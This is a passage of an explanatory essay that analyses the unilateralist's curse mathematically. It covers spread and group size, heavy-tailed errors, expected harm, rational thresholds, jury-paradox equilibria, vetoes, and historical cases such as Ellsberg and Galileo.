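When an initiative looks terrible to the average decider, doubling the spread of judgments raises the chance that someone acts by as much as having hundreds of times as many deciders would. Doubling the number of deciders has the larger effect only when the average judgment is less than about 0.93 standard deviations below neutral, measured before the spread is doubled. This threshold is the same for any group size.

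Some of these doublings are more likely than others, though. It is hard to see what would make twenty governments disagree twice as widely about the same climate programme, but cheaper technology could multiply the number of deciders by fifty. In Armstrong's extension of the aerosol example, most cities could afford to act. If a thousand cities could act and judged as independently as the twenty nations, the chance of action at z = 3 would rise from 2.7% to 74.1%. The number of deciders can therefore account for most of a real increase in risk, even if doubling it has the smallest effect of the three.

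Taking logarithms of the formula shows how the conditions combine:

−ln(1 − P) = N × (−ln Φ(z))

The left side is zero when action is impossible and grows without limit as action becomes certain. On this scale, the number of deciders multiplies whatever risk the distance has created. On the percentage scale, the combined effect depends on the starting risk. Starting again from 10.9%, doubling the number of deciders adds 10 percentage points and doubling the spread adds 47, but doing both adds 71, which is more than the sum of the separate effects. Starting from z = 1, where the chance is already 57.8%, the separate effects are 24 and 26 points and the joint effect is 40, which is less than their sum. The conditions reinforce one another while the risk is low, but once it is high, a second condition has little room to raise it further.

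Suppose V = −2 and s = 2, so there is a 57.8% chance that at least one of five deciders acts. Halving the spread would cut this to 10.9% with the same five deciders. Letting fewer people act unilaterally can't lower the risk as far, because even a single decider would act 15.9% of the time. It can remove only the risk that the extra deciders add.

For the ten organisations in *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, better checking lowers the chance that at least one makes the mistake from 65.1% to 26.3%. Cutting the number of organisations to three, with each one's error rate still at 10%, would lower it to 27.1%, which is about the same reduction.

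The essay also describes a variant in which no organisation can start an AI rights movement alone but any two can. If each of the ten still errs 10% of the time, the chance that at least two do so is 26.4%, nearly the same as with the better checking. Requiring one partner is much less restrictive than requiring a majority vote, yet it removes more than half the risk. The protection weakens as the group grows, and with thirty organisations the chance that at least two err is 81.6%.

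### The shape of large errors

All these comparisons rely on the thin tails of the normal distribution, which make very large errors extremely rare. The spread doesn't determine how thin the tails are, so two groups with the same spread can have very different chances of producing one wildly optimistic member.

The Laplace distribution, a common alternative to the normal distribution, has more very small errors and more very large ones. Each additional standard deviation of distance cuts the chance of a large enough error by a constant factor of about four, whereas in the normal distribution that factor grows with distance.

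Heavy tails can also arise when each person's errors are normally distributed, if some people are more careless than others. Suppose deciders come from a population where four fifths judge with a spread of 0.5 and the rest with a spread of 2, the same mix as in the earlier group of four careful people and one careless one.

The next table gives the number of deciders needed for a 50% chance of action. The standard deviation is 1 in every column.

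| Distance z | Evenly spread errors | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Careful and careless mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | never | 30 | 23 | 21 |
| 3 | never | 513 | 96 | 52 |
| 4 | never | 21,900 | 396 | 152 |

In the top row, heavier tails make the group slightly safer. If a few errors are very large, the others must be smaller to keep the standard deviation the same, and someone can act on an initiative only one spread from neutral without making a very large error. By the third row, where z = 3, heavier tails make the group less safe. A group with Laplace errors needs about 96 members for an even chance of action, less than a fifth of the number needed with normal errors, and the mixed group needs about 52.

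The shape of the distribution of judgments matters most for initiatives that almost everyone thinks are bad, where it is very hard to observe. From twenty recorded judgments, we can estimate the spread fairly well but learn almost nothing about how often someone will be off by four times the spread. So if an initiative is far from neutral, any claim that a group is too small to have a member who is optimistic enough to act is unreliable.

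Armstrong gives a reason to expect trouble in gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new abilities in order to study them. He argues that researchers' usual tools and habits developed for standard research problems, and he sees no reason to think they are well calibrated for large tail risks. He adds that defending one's own project is normal and even obligatory in competitive science, but that this kind of work calls for more care. His argument is about wide disagreement, not the shape of the distribution. But if some researchers have adapted their methods to such risks and others haven't, their judgments would resemble the mixed population in the table, and a model with a single normal curve would understate the danger.

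### Chance of action and expected harm

An initiative that is very likely to go ahead may do very little damage. To compare initiatives by the damage they can be expected to do, multiply the size of the loss by the chance that someone causes it:

expected harm = |V| × P

This is the average loss over many repetitions, counting zero whenever everyone refrains. Bostrom and colleagues give the same quantity with a minus sign, as the expected value that naive deciders obtain from a harmful initiative. With s = 1, it comes to:

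| True value V | One decider | Five deciders | A hundred deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| −0.5 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1.80 |
| −3 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

Five deciders launch the initiative worth −0.1 about 95% of the time, but their average loss is only 0.10. They launch the one worth −1 much less often, yet their average loss is six times as large. The average loss is low when an initiative is only slightly harmful or so harmful that almost nobody wants to act, and highest somewhere in between.

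Expected harm peaks at a more negative V, and at a higher level, as the group grows. The peak is 0.17 near V = −0.75 for one decider, 0.58 near −1 for five, and 1.80 near −1.95 for a hundred. A lone decider rarely launches an initiative as bad as −2, so the expected harm from such an initiative is small, but with a hundred deciders it is close to the maximum.

Adding deciders therefore multiplies the expected harm from severe initiatives more than from mild ones. Going from one decider to a hundred roughly doubles the expected harm from an initiative worth −0.1, because a single person would already launch it nearly half the time. For an initiative worth −3, the same change multiplies expected harm by 94. When the chance of an individual mistake is tiny, the group's risk is almost proportional to its size.

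The total harm from the curse also depends on which initiatives come up. Suppose harmful initiatives of every value are equally common. Those within half a spread of neutral would then account for 39% of the harmful launches by groups of five, but only about an eighth of the damage. With groups of a hundred, they would account for a fifth of the harmful launches and 4% of the damage. Someone who kept a record of unilateral mistakes would find many that did little damage, and could easily conclude that the curse does little harm overall.

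The spread and the average judgment affect expected harm differently. In the earlier example of five deciders with V = −2 and s = 1, expected harm is 0.22. Either doubling the spread or halving the loss raises the chance of action to 57.8%. But doubling the spread raises expected harm to 1.16, while halving the loss raises it only to 0.58, because the initiative is then half as bad. Doubling the number of deciders instead raises expected harm to 0.41. For a group of a given size, expected harm at the worst value of V is proportional to the spread.

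The worst initiatives cause little expected harm in the table only because normal errors are so rarely large enough to make them look good. With Laplace errors of the same spread, five deciders facing an initiative worth −4 have an expected harm of 0.035, 55 times the figure for normal errors.

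## The view that rational deciders correct for being one of many

Every figure so far is for naive deciders. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that a rational decider who knows about the others would not act on every positive judgment. In a group of such deciders, the chance of a harmful action need not approach 100%, however large the group. The 2016 paper also discusses rational deciders, so the disagreement is over whether people could ever reason this way.

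### Judging as if nobody else will act

Suppose one of the scientists who accidentally created an airborne form of HIV thinks that publishing the discovery would do more good than harm. If a colleague publishes anyway, her choice changes nothing, so it matters only if all the others stay silent, in which case she is *decisive*. She should therefore judge the value of publishing on the assumption that she is decisive.

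On that assumption, she can infer her colleagues' judgments from their silence. If they would publish whenever they judged it beneficial, each of them must have judged it harmful. Since she is no better a judge than they are, she has probably missed something and should stay silent too.

She can reason as if her colleagues will stay silent even if she thinks it quite likely that one of them will publish, because she can do nothing about that. The scientists can also choose at different times, as long as none of them knows what the others have chosen.

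A calculation with two deciders shows how much difference this makes. Suppose, as Bostrom and colleagues do, that the true values of initiatives follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that judgments have a spread of 1. A lone decider whose judgment is +0.5 should estimate the true value at +0.25, because on average half of a high judgment is error, and should therefore act. If there is a second decider, who is naive and has refrained, the best estimate drops to −0.13, and the first decider should refrain too.

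Economists call the equivalent behaviour in auctions *bid shading*. To avoid the winner's curse, a bidder offers only what the object would be worth if their bid won, which would mean everyone else had estimated less. When any one member can block an initiative, each should instead decide as if everyone else supported it. The giantess Þökk, for example, should have considered that her refusal to weep for Baldr would matter only if everything else in the world had wept.

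### The optimal threshold

Bostrom and colleagues turn this reasoning into a rule that every decider can follow, which is to act only if their judgment exceeds a threshold T above zero. The best T is the one that gives the group the highest average payoff when everyone uses it:

average payoff = average of V × (1 − Φ(T − V)^N)

The average is over all the true values that initiatives might have. A low threshold lets through too many initiatives with negative V, and a high one stops too many with positive V. The payoff peaks where its slope is zero, which is where V averages zero across cases in which one decider's judgment is exactly T and the other N − 1 judgments are all below T. So the best threshold for the group is also the one a decider would reach by assuming that they are decisive.

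The paper gives optimal thresholds of 0.54 for two deciders and 1 for four. The thresholds for five and twenty in this table come from solving the same condition, and the percentages from the formula for P:

| Deciders | Optimal threshold | V = −1, naive | V = −1, with threshold | V = +1, naive | V = +1, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 29.2% | 12.0% | 97.5% | 89.6% |
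| 4 | 1.00 | 49.9% | 8.8% | 99.9% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 1.13 | 57.8% | 8.0% | 99.99% | 94.9% |
| 20 | 1.84 | 96.8% | 4.4% | over 99.99% | 98.9% |

With four deciders, the threshold lowers the chance of launching the harmful initiative by 41 percentage points and the chance of launching the good one by only 6. Raising T by one spread adds 1 to the standardised distance z, so four rational deciders launch an initiative worth −1 exactly as often as four naive deciders launch one worth −2.

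In this table, the chance of harmful action falls as the number of rational deciders grows, unlike with naive deciders, and the chance of carrying out a good initiative rises as the number of rational deciders increases from two. By this measure, twenty rational governments deciding separately about sulphate aerosols would do better than one.

This happens because the highest of many normal errors becomes more predictable as the group grows. The optimal threshold is close to the median of that highest error, which is 1.13 for five deciders. An initiative of neutral value therefore goes ahead about half the time, whatever the group's size, as with one naive decider. If the highest judgment is well above the threshold, the most likely reason is that the initiative is good. With a thousand deciders, the threshold is about 3.2, and the initiative worth −1 goes ahead a little over 1% of the time.

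### Why neither acting nor refraining is a stable rule

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses a simpler model and gets a less encouraging result. An initiative is either good or bad, with equal probability. Each decider receives one favourable or unfavourable signal, which is correct with probability p, independently of the other deciders' signals. All the deciders want the same outcome, and they can't communicate.

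The post looks for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing their own strategy alone. Suppose that everyone acts if and only if their signal is favourable. A decider with a favourable signal who is decisive must then be facing N − 1 colleagues with unfavourable ones. Her signal cancels one of theirs, which leaves N − 2 counting against the initiative. Bayes' rule puts the chance that it is good at

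1 / (1 + (p/(1−p))^(N−2))

With five deciders and signals that are correct 75% of the time, this chance is 1 in 28, or 3.6%. She would do better to refrain, so acting on one's own signal is not an equilibrium. The proof needs at least three deciders because with only two, the opposing signals cancel exactly and the chance is 50%.

Having everyone refrain does not solve the problem, because if the others refrain whatever their signals, their inaction is no longer evidence about whether the initiative is good. A decider with a favourable signal is then certain to be decisive and 75% sure that the initiative is good, so she should act. But if everyone reasons this way, every decider with a favourable signal acts, and the original problem returns.

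Deciders can solve this problem by randomising. Each refrains after an unfavourable signal and acts with probability a after a favourable one. A colleague's inaction is then weak evidence against the initiative, because the colleague may have had a favourable signal and held back. The more often colleagues act on favourable signals, the stronger this evidence is. In equilibrium, a is such that a decider who has a favourable signal, and whose choice determines the outcome, is just confident enough to act.

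This required confidence is q. If acting on a bad initiative and missing a good one are equally costly, q is one half. If wrongly acting costs more, q is higher. The condition for equilibrium, written in odds, is

(p/(1−p)) × ((1 − ap)/(1 − a(1−p)))^(N−1) = q/(1−q)

The first factor is the decider's own favourable signal, and the second is the evidence from everyone else's silence. With p = 0.75 and q = 0.5, a decider with a favourable signal acts 70% of the time in a group of three, 43% in a group of five, and 15% in a group of fifteen.

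Fifteen naive deciders with such signals would launch a bad initiative 98.7% of the time. Rational ones launch it 42.6% of the time.

When q is low and the group is small, deciders can all act on their own signals without randomising, even after allowing for the others. Suppose there are three deciders, their signals are correct 60% of the time, and they need only 10% confidence to act. If one signal is favourable and two are unfavourable, there is still a 40% chance that the initiative is good, which is well above the 10% they need.

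### The limit for large groups

As the group grows, each member with a favourable signal becomes less likely to act, and a falls roughly in proportion to 1/N. The average number of people who act on a bad initiative therefore settles at a fixed level. With p = 0.75 and q = 0.5 that level is 0.55, whether the group has a thousand members or a million. When many people each have a tiny chance of acting and the average number who act is c, the chance that nobody acts is e^(−c). In general, the chance that a large group carries out a harmful initiative approaches

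1 − [q(1−p)/((1−q)p)]^((1−p)/(2p−1))

This applies when p is greater than q. If p is less than q, even a favourable signal doesn't make anyone confident enough to act.

For q = 0.5, the limits are:

| Accuracy p | Harmful initiative goes ahead | Good initiative does not | One person deciding alone errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 56% | 30% | 40% |
| 0.75 | 42% | 19% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 8% | 10% |

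In this model, adding more deciders no longer makes a harmful action certain, but the noise in people's signals still determines how likely it is. The risk is close to its limit in all large groups, so a large group of rational deciders can reduce its risk by making its signals less noisy, but hardly at all by losing members.

Requiring more confidence also means missing more good initiatives. If the deciders with p = 0.75 required 70% confidence rather than 50%, the harmful initiative would go ahead only 12% of the time, but they would miss the good one 69% of the time. By contrast, large groups with p = 0.6 that require only 10% confidence carry out harmful initiatives 99.5% of the time. They knowingly accept this because they regard missing a good initiative as nine times as bad as carrying out a harmful one.

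The post says Bostrom and colleagues may have been too generous in saying that rationality lifts the curse. But in their 2016 paper, that phrase refers to Aumann's theorem, which requires people to know one another's conclusions. They claim only that deciders who can't communicate can "manage the curse".

### The same result in a jury room

The mathematics comes from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), a paper about juries that must be unanimous to convict. Any one juror can prevent a conviction, just as any one decider can launch an initiative, so a vote to acquit corresponds to acting. Acquitting a guilty defendant corresponds to carrying out a harmful initiative, and convicting an innocent one to missing a good initiative. With these substitutions, and with the confidence required to convict converted into the confidence required to acquit, the post's limits agree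 with the jury model's.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer's paper is famous for finding that, when verdicts must be unanimous, larger juries may convict innocent people more often. It also found that unanimity can make both kinds of error likely. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* uses the name "Jury Paradox" for the fact that under unanimity the risk of convicting an innocent person never disappears, however large the jury. For initiatives, the counterpart of this risk is doing nothing when action would have been right, which becomes more likely as the group grows. With p = 0.75 and q = 0.5, rational deciders miss a good initiative 11% of the time in a group of three, 14% in a group of five and 18% in a group of fifteen. Their chance of launching a harmful one barely changes, from 43.7% with three to 42.6% with fifteen.

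The jury result is less reassuring about the unilateralist's curse when both kinds of error are considered together. A single person with 75% accuracy, deciding alone, makes the wrong choice 25% of the time. A large group of rational people with the same individual accuracy is wrong 42% of the time about harmful initiatives and 19% of the time about good ones, or 31% on average.

### Why the two models disagree about large groups

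In the model with normal errors, by contrast, rational deciders did better in larger groups. This is because a decider can learn from whether a judgment is slightly or overwhelmingly favourable, whereas a two-valued signal is always equally strong.

Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, replaced the two signals with a continuous range. Jurors then vote according to a cut-off, as the deciders in the 2016 paper do, and no longer need to randomise, because only someone whose signal falls exactly on the cut-off is indifferent. Duggan and Martinelli regarded the randomising as an artefact of having two signals, but they thought the persistent errors under unanimity were fully general.

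That turned out to be too strong. *Convergence results for unanimous voting* (Martinelli, 2002) derives a condition under which unanimous voting approaches the decision that perfectly informed voters would make, and shows that this condition matches one Paul Milgrom found for auctions in 1979. *Voting to Persuade* (Wong, Yang and Zhao, 2022) studies a related model, in which a committee advises a decision maker. It assumes that signals can be arbitrarily precise, and finds that a large enough committee can bring about the right choice every time. It also warns that two-valued signals can give drastically different results from continuous ones.

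The limit formula shows why precision matters. With q = 0.5, it depends only on L, the factor by which the most favourable evidence raises the odds that the initiative is good:

limiting chance of harmful action = 1 − L^(−1/(L−1))

A signal that is correct 75% of the time has L = 3, which gives the 42% in the table. If L were 100, the limit would be 4.5%. With normal errors, L has no upper bound. If the true value must be either −1 or +1, a judgment of 3 multiplies the odds in favour by about 400, and higher judgments multiply them by more. Deciders in a large group can act only on evidence that strong, because if the initiative is good, someone will probably have it.

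With Laplace errors of the same spread, no judgment can multiply the odds by more than about 17, and the chance of harmful action levels off at 16%. Very large errors are then common enough that an extremely hopeful judgment is little better evidence than a moderately hopeful one. Errors in real judgments are probably more like this. If someone's estimate of a climate programme is five spreads above what everyone else would accept, a mistake in the calculation is a more plausible explanation than uniquely good evidence. So the falling risk in the table of thresholds is probably a best case for rational deciders, and it is safer to expect the risk to level off.

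### What is best for the group and for each member

Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that a rule requiring people to hold back need not give them a reason to break it. His deciders have the same preferences, are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence, and can't communicate. If they all follow the best common strategy, none of them can improve the expected outcome by departing from it alone.

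In the proof, the chance that nobody acts is a product with one factor for each decider, so the expected outcome changes linearly when only one decider changes strategy. Because the deciders are identical, a small change by one of them has 1/N of the effect of the same change by all. So if one decider could gain by changing alone, the whole group could gain by changing slightly in the same direction, and their common strategy wouldn't have been the best. Duggan and Martinelli credit a similar result for juries to Andrew McLennan.

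But Armstrong also shows that if the best strategy involves randomising, a single decider can change her own probabilities without changing the expected outcome. Suppose one member of the group of fifteen starts acting on every favourable signal instead of 15% of them. The chance of launching a bad initiative rises from 43% to 55%, and the chance of missing a good one falls from 18% to 5%. The average error stays at 30%, so she has no reason to stick to 15%. If all fifteen reason this way and act on every favourable signal, the chance of launching a bad initiative returns to 98.7%.

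His theorem covers only strategies that everyone shares, and Armstrong thinks deciders could plausibly do better if they had different roles. In the two-signal model, they do. The error rate is 25% if one of the fifteen decides alone and the other fourteen always refrain, compared with 30% if they randomise. Bostrom and colleagues suggest an arrangement of this kind, in which only the tallest person able to act may do so. The deciders don't have to calculate thresholds, but they must somehow agree on the arrangement and know who is tallest.

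### How much a decider has to know

To calculate the optimal threshold, a decider needs to know how many others there are, how large their errors are, whether those errors are independent, what initiatives of this kind are usually worth, and how the others are reasoning. Bostrom and colleagues say their calculation assumes this knowledge. A mistake about any of it can undo much of the benefit of the correction.

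The number of deciders is often the hardest thing to find out. If twenty deciders each believe there are only four, they will use a threshold of 1, and an initiative worth −1 will go ahead 36.9% of the time, compared with 4.4% if they knew the true number. Overestimating the number is also harmful. A sole decider who believes there are twenty will carry out an initiative worth +1 only 20% of the time, compared with 84.1% if they followed their own judgment.

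The size of the errors matters as much. Suppose four deciders use a threshold of 1 because they think the spread of their errors is 1, when it is actually 2. For the initiative worth −1, the standardised distance is (1 + 1)/2 = 1 rather than 2, and the chance that at least one of them acts is 49.9%. Four naive deciders with a spread of 1 would run the same risk. People who underestimate how often they are wrong will also set their thresholds too low, so the correction is weakest in the groups that most need it.

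Thresholds also depend on what deciders expect before they look at the evidence. If initiatives of a certain kind were worth −1 on average rather than zero, the optimal threshold for four deciders would be about 1.5. Dangerous technologies may well be like this, but people who disagree about a technology tend to disagree about this initial expectation too.

A rational decider's best threshold also depends on the thresholds the others use. With one rational partner, the decider should act only on estimates above 0.54. With one naive partner, the sole change is that the threshold rises to 0.84, because a naive partner's decision not to act is stronger evidence that the initiative is bad. If the partner never acts, the best threshold is zero. One rational person can't do much for a naive group. If one of five naive deciders is replaced by someone who never acts, the chance of launching the initiative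 worth −1 falls only from 57.8% to 49.9%.

Bostrom and colleagues conclude that this approach will typically be infeasible, because human beings are at best approximations of rational agents and have limited powers of calculation. Piccione and Rubinstein give a more specific reason for doubt in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, where they report that people fail to see that two weak positive signals of a rare event add up to strong evidence for it. A decisive scientist has to combine the signals of colleagues she hasn't heard from, which is presumably harder.

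*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* is more hopeful, arguing that deciders can correct for their number without starting from identical priors, especially if their signals are accurate. It cites jury experiments and auctions in which people seem to behave much as the theory predicts. Partial corrections also help. Someone who can't calculate a threshold can still require stronger evidence than usual after noticing that many people could take an action and none has. If four deciders raised their thresholds only to 0.5, half the optimal amount, the chance of launching the initiative worth −1 would fall from 49.9% to 24.2%.

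A harder problem for the argument is that the deciders in all these models have the same goal. If the other nineteen governments refrain from releasing aerosols because they have seen worse forecasts, the twentieth should take their restraint as evidence. But if it thinks they differ from it only in their values, it can learn little about the climate from their restraint. It may then release aerosols without reasoning badly, and the more governments there are with different values, the more likely one of them is to do so.

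## The view that unilateral action does as much good as harm

Deciders who correct for how many of them there are give up some good initiatives to avoid bad ones. Some critics of the unilateralist's curse think people who invoke it pay too little attention to that loss. One argument is that a lone member who blocks a good initiative makes the same kind of mistake as a member who launches a bad one. Another is that people who acted alone have mostly done good.

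### When any one member can block

Besides the myth of Baldr, Bostrom and colleagues give everyday examples of initiatives that any one member of a group can *spoil*. One missing actor can stop a rehearsal, one absent member can leave a committee without a quorum, and one signatory can keep a treaty from taking effect by failing to ratify it. Bostrom and colleagues call these cases formally equivalent to the original problem, with the sign reversed.

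If everyone has a veto, the initiative goes ahead only if all N judgments are above zero. Each member judges it good with probability Φ(m/s), so the chance that somebody blocks it is

1 − Φ(m/s)^N

With V = +1, s = 1 and five members, the chance that at least one member vetoes is 57.8%, the same as the chance that at least one of five unilateral deciders launches an initiative worth −1. Vetoes likewise block good initiatives most often when judgments vary widely, the average judgment is only slightly above zero, and many members can block. A treaty that needs twenty ratifications fails 36.9% of the time if it is worth +2 and 96.8% of the time if it is worth +1.

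Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council has a veto. In the Council's early years, the Soviet Union often used its veto to keep new members out of the United Nations. More recently, the United States has blocked resolutions criticising Israel, and Russia and China have blocked resolutions on Syria. Bostrom and colleagues accept that some of these vetoes reflect national interests, but others may reflect honest differences about the common good. When the United States vetoed a resolution on Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the resolution would hinder peace talks. A count of vetoes can't show how much good the curse prevents, because nobody knows which vetoes were honest mistakes.

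Contributors to LessWrong have applied the same reasoning to censorship. An author who publishes an article that others consider dangerous acts unilaterally. But if a board reads drafts in advance and any one reader can stop publication, each reader can also act unilaterally, and the risk is that a good article is blocked rather than that a harmful one is published. Five such readers would block 57.8% of the articles worth +1. The board could avoid this by voting.

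Veto-holders can also correct for being one of many by raising their estimates of a project's benefit, as Armstrong advises. Under the assumptions that gave five unilateral deciders a threshold of +1.13, five veto-holders should each block a project only if they judge its value to be below −1.13.

Under the 2016 paper's proposed remedy, the *principle of conformity*, people acting for the common good should become less likely to launch or spoil an initiative alone, by enough to remove the group's bias. Because the remedy covers both cases, the symmetry is not an objection to the paper, though it does count against anyone who cites the curse only when they want to stop something.

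Conformity among veto-holders can also be bad for everyone else. In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues imagine a cartel of mafia bosses that any one of them can destroy by withdrawing. The bosses may believe that they are serving the common good, in which case each of them should stay in under the principle of conformity, even though the rest of society would be better off if they failed to cooperate.

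In practice a veto is often less final than a launch. A treaty that fails this year may pass next year, and countries that lose a vote in the Security Council can sometimes act together outside it. By contrast, nobody can take back a virus that has escaped. This difference comes from what happens after the decision, and it disappears when delay does as much harm as the wrong action.

### The average over many initiatives

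A group that launches too many bad initiatives may still do more good than harm overall. To find out, we need to average over all the initiatives that might come up. Suppose that the deciders are naive and that, as in the calculation of the optimal thresholds, s = 1 and true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

If the group launched everything, its average gain would be zero, because the good and bad initiatives would cancel out. Any gain must therefore come from the initiatives it leaves alone, and leaving one alone saves the group −V. Everyone refrains when every decider's error is below −V. The N errors and −V are N + 1 independent draws from the same standard normal distribution, so everyone refrains exactly when −V is the highest of the N + 1. Each draw is equally likely to be the highest, so this happens with probability 1/(N + 1), and −V is then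 on average as large as the highest of N + 1 draws. It follows that

average gain = (average highest of N + 1 standard normal draws) / (N + 1)

For five deciders, the highest of six draws averages 1.267, and a sixth of that is 0.211.

| Deciders | Share of initiatives launched | Average gain per initiative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.282 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.282 |
| 5 | 83% | 0.211 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.144 |
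| 100 | 99% | 0.025 |
| Perfect knowledge | 50% | 0.399 |

The average gain never becomes negative, however many deciders there are. The deciders know something about each initiative, but as their number grows, the group launches nearly everything, so their knowledge makes little difference. One decider gains about 0.34 from good initiatives and loses 0.06 on bad ones. Five deciders gain almost all of the 0.40 available from good initiatives but lose 0.19 on bad ones.

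Five veto-holders also have an average gain of 0.211. They launch only a sixth of all initiatives, those for which −V is the lowest of the six draws, and these again have an average value of 1.267. So when good and bad initiatives are equally common and equally large, giving everyone the power to act wastes exactly as much information as giving everyone a veto.

A second decider makes no difference to the average outcome, because the second decider changes what happens only when the first says no and the second says yes. Initiatives that split two people this way are worth zero on average.

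Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, use split decisions to compare a polyarchy, where either of two people can accept a project, with a hierarchy, where both must. Suppose that a share α of projects are good and gain x₁, while the rest lose x₂, and that one person accepts a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with probability p₂. The polyarchy does better if

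α × x₁ × p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − α) × x₂ × p₂(1 − p₂)

The polyarchy does better if the projects the two people disagree about are worth accepting on average. If each person judges both kinds of project correctly 84.1% of the time, p₁(1 − p₁) and p₂(1 − p₂) are equal and cancel out. The polyarchy then does better exactly when the average value of all projects is above zero.

There is evidence that real organisations face this trade-off, even where luck has a large effect on results. Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, examined more than 150,000 stock-picking decisions by 609 mutual funds. He worked out each fund's decision rule from descriptions by the research firm Morningstar, then checked the later returns of the stocks it bought and passed over. Funds that required more of their managers to agree approved fewer purchases, made fewer bad ones and missed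 more good ones. But a fund can sell a bad stock, so the study doesn't show how to weigh the two errors when an action is irreversible.

### What the two sides disagree about

Initiatives may well be good or bad on average. The next table moves the centre of the distribution of true values and keeps everything else the same:

| | Average initiative worth −0.5 | Worth 0 | Worth +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
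| One decider | 0.084 | 0.282 | 0.584 |
| Five, any can launch | −0.065 | 0.211 | 0.588 |
| Five, any can block | 0.088 | 0.211 | 0.435 |
| A hundred, any can launch | −0.418 | 0.025 | 0.506 |
| A hundred, any can block | 0.006 | 0.025 | 0.082 |

As the number of unilateral deciders grows, they launch nearly every initiative, so their gain approaches the average value of all initiatives. As the number of veto-holders grows, hardly anything is launched and the gain approaches zero. For large groups, the choice between free action and universal vetoes therefore depends on whether the average initiative is good or bad. A single naive decider does more good than harm if at least about 19% of initiatives are good. This threshold rises to about 36% for five unilateral deciders and about 49% for a hundred.

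David Hornbein thinks the average initiative is worth well above zero. In *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, he claims that unilateral action does far more good than harm in most areas. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that people should act on their own judgment, because a group has better options than giving everyone a veto. When the average initiative is worth zero, a majority vote among five people gains 0.352, compared with 0.211 if any of them can act alone. When the average is +0.5, the vote gains 0.65 and unilateral action gains 0.59. Unilateral action does better than the vote only if the average initiative is worth more than about 1.4, at which point about 92% of initiatives are good.

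That comparison ignores the effort of holding a vote and assumes that bad initiatives can do as much damage as good ones do good. Often they can't. If someone writes a bad piece of free software, people can keep using a better one. Armstrong makes a similar point about entrepreneurs. The curse may be a good reason for each of them to doubt that they will succeed, but it isn't an argument against entrepreneurship, because a market depends on people trying ideas that most others think worthless. If bad initiatives did no damage, five unilateral deciders would gain 0.40 on average, almost as much as people with perfect knowledge, and adding more deciders could only help.

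### The test against history

Bostrom and colleagues raise the historical objection themselves. They propose to "backtest" the principle of conformity by asking whether the world would have been better if people had always followed it, and they concede that the answer is unclear. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks and dissidents whose contemporaries were hostile to their work.

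The 2013 working paper, but not the 2016 paper, applies the test to Galileo. The principle seems to imply that he should have listened to the Catholic Church and stopped investigating and promoting the theory that the earth goes round the sun. Bostrom and colleagues call this "embarrassing" for their argument. They suggest in a note that Galileo may not have faced a true unilateralist situation, since it is unclear whether many others could have done what he did or whether everyone involved cared only about the common good.

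The note is reasonable, though limited. A less convincing defence is that Galileo could have gone on believing his theory in private, since Bostrom and colleagues sum up one way of following the principle as "comply in action, defy in thought". But promoting the theory was the action in dispute, and people can't correct others' mistakes with a theory they keep private.

Both versions discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with the necessary security clearance presumably thought leaking them would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among everyone able to leak the documents, he would have had to keep quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have favoured the leak.

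That reply defends Ellsberg, but it makes the test much easier to pass. Someone who already knows that a leak turned out well can always find a group that would have supported it. The outsiders also didn't know what was in the documents. The working paper considers a similar problem, in which experts can't consult the public without revealing a dangerous discovery, and suggests imagining how people would vote if they knew the secret. Ellsberg could have done this before the leak, but he would have had to guess the result, and a person who badly wants to publish will tend to guess that the vote would favor publishing.

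Hornbein gives four more examples, which fit the model to different degrees. Oskar Schindler protected Jewish workers from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman helped people escape from slavery. Their opponents did not share their goals, so the opposition was not evidence that the rescues were a mistake. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm in 1983. His decision was closer to vetoing an action than to taking one, so it is an example of beneficial spoiling. Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, fits best, because the colleagues who rejected his advice also wanted their patients to live.

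More generally, a list of famous cases can overstate how often unilateral action does good. Suppose again that five people can act and that initiatives are worth zero on average. About 60% of their launches are beneficial. But among launches whose true value is above 2 or below −2, about 95% are beneficial, because a very harmful initiative seldom looks good to anyone. A historian who recorded only these dramatic cases would conclude that unilateral action nearly always works, even though the same five people would have done much better with a vote. Bostrom and colleagues similarly suspect that successes may stand out because they have been more extreme than the failures, though less frequent.

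The basic model also can't explain why nearly everyone seems to have opposed something very good in so many of the famous cases. If an initiative is worth +2 and errors are independent and unbiased, the chance that at least four of five people think it harmful is roughly one in 760,000. The most likely explanation is that contemporaries shared a bias against these initiatives, and such a bias is a better argument for unilateral action than the list of successes.

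### Reluctance to act

People hold back for many reasons besides their judgment of an initiative. Hornbein mentions instinctive conformity, loyalty to friends and the punishment of dissenters, which ranges from execution and torture to lawsuits and lost promotions. All of these mean that people must judge an initiative more favorably before they act on it. He considers the difficulty of finding better ways of doing things the most important obstacle. Unlike the others, this one is a reason for more caution, because if improvements are hard to find, most departures from established practice will be mistakes.

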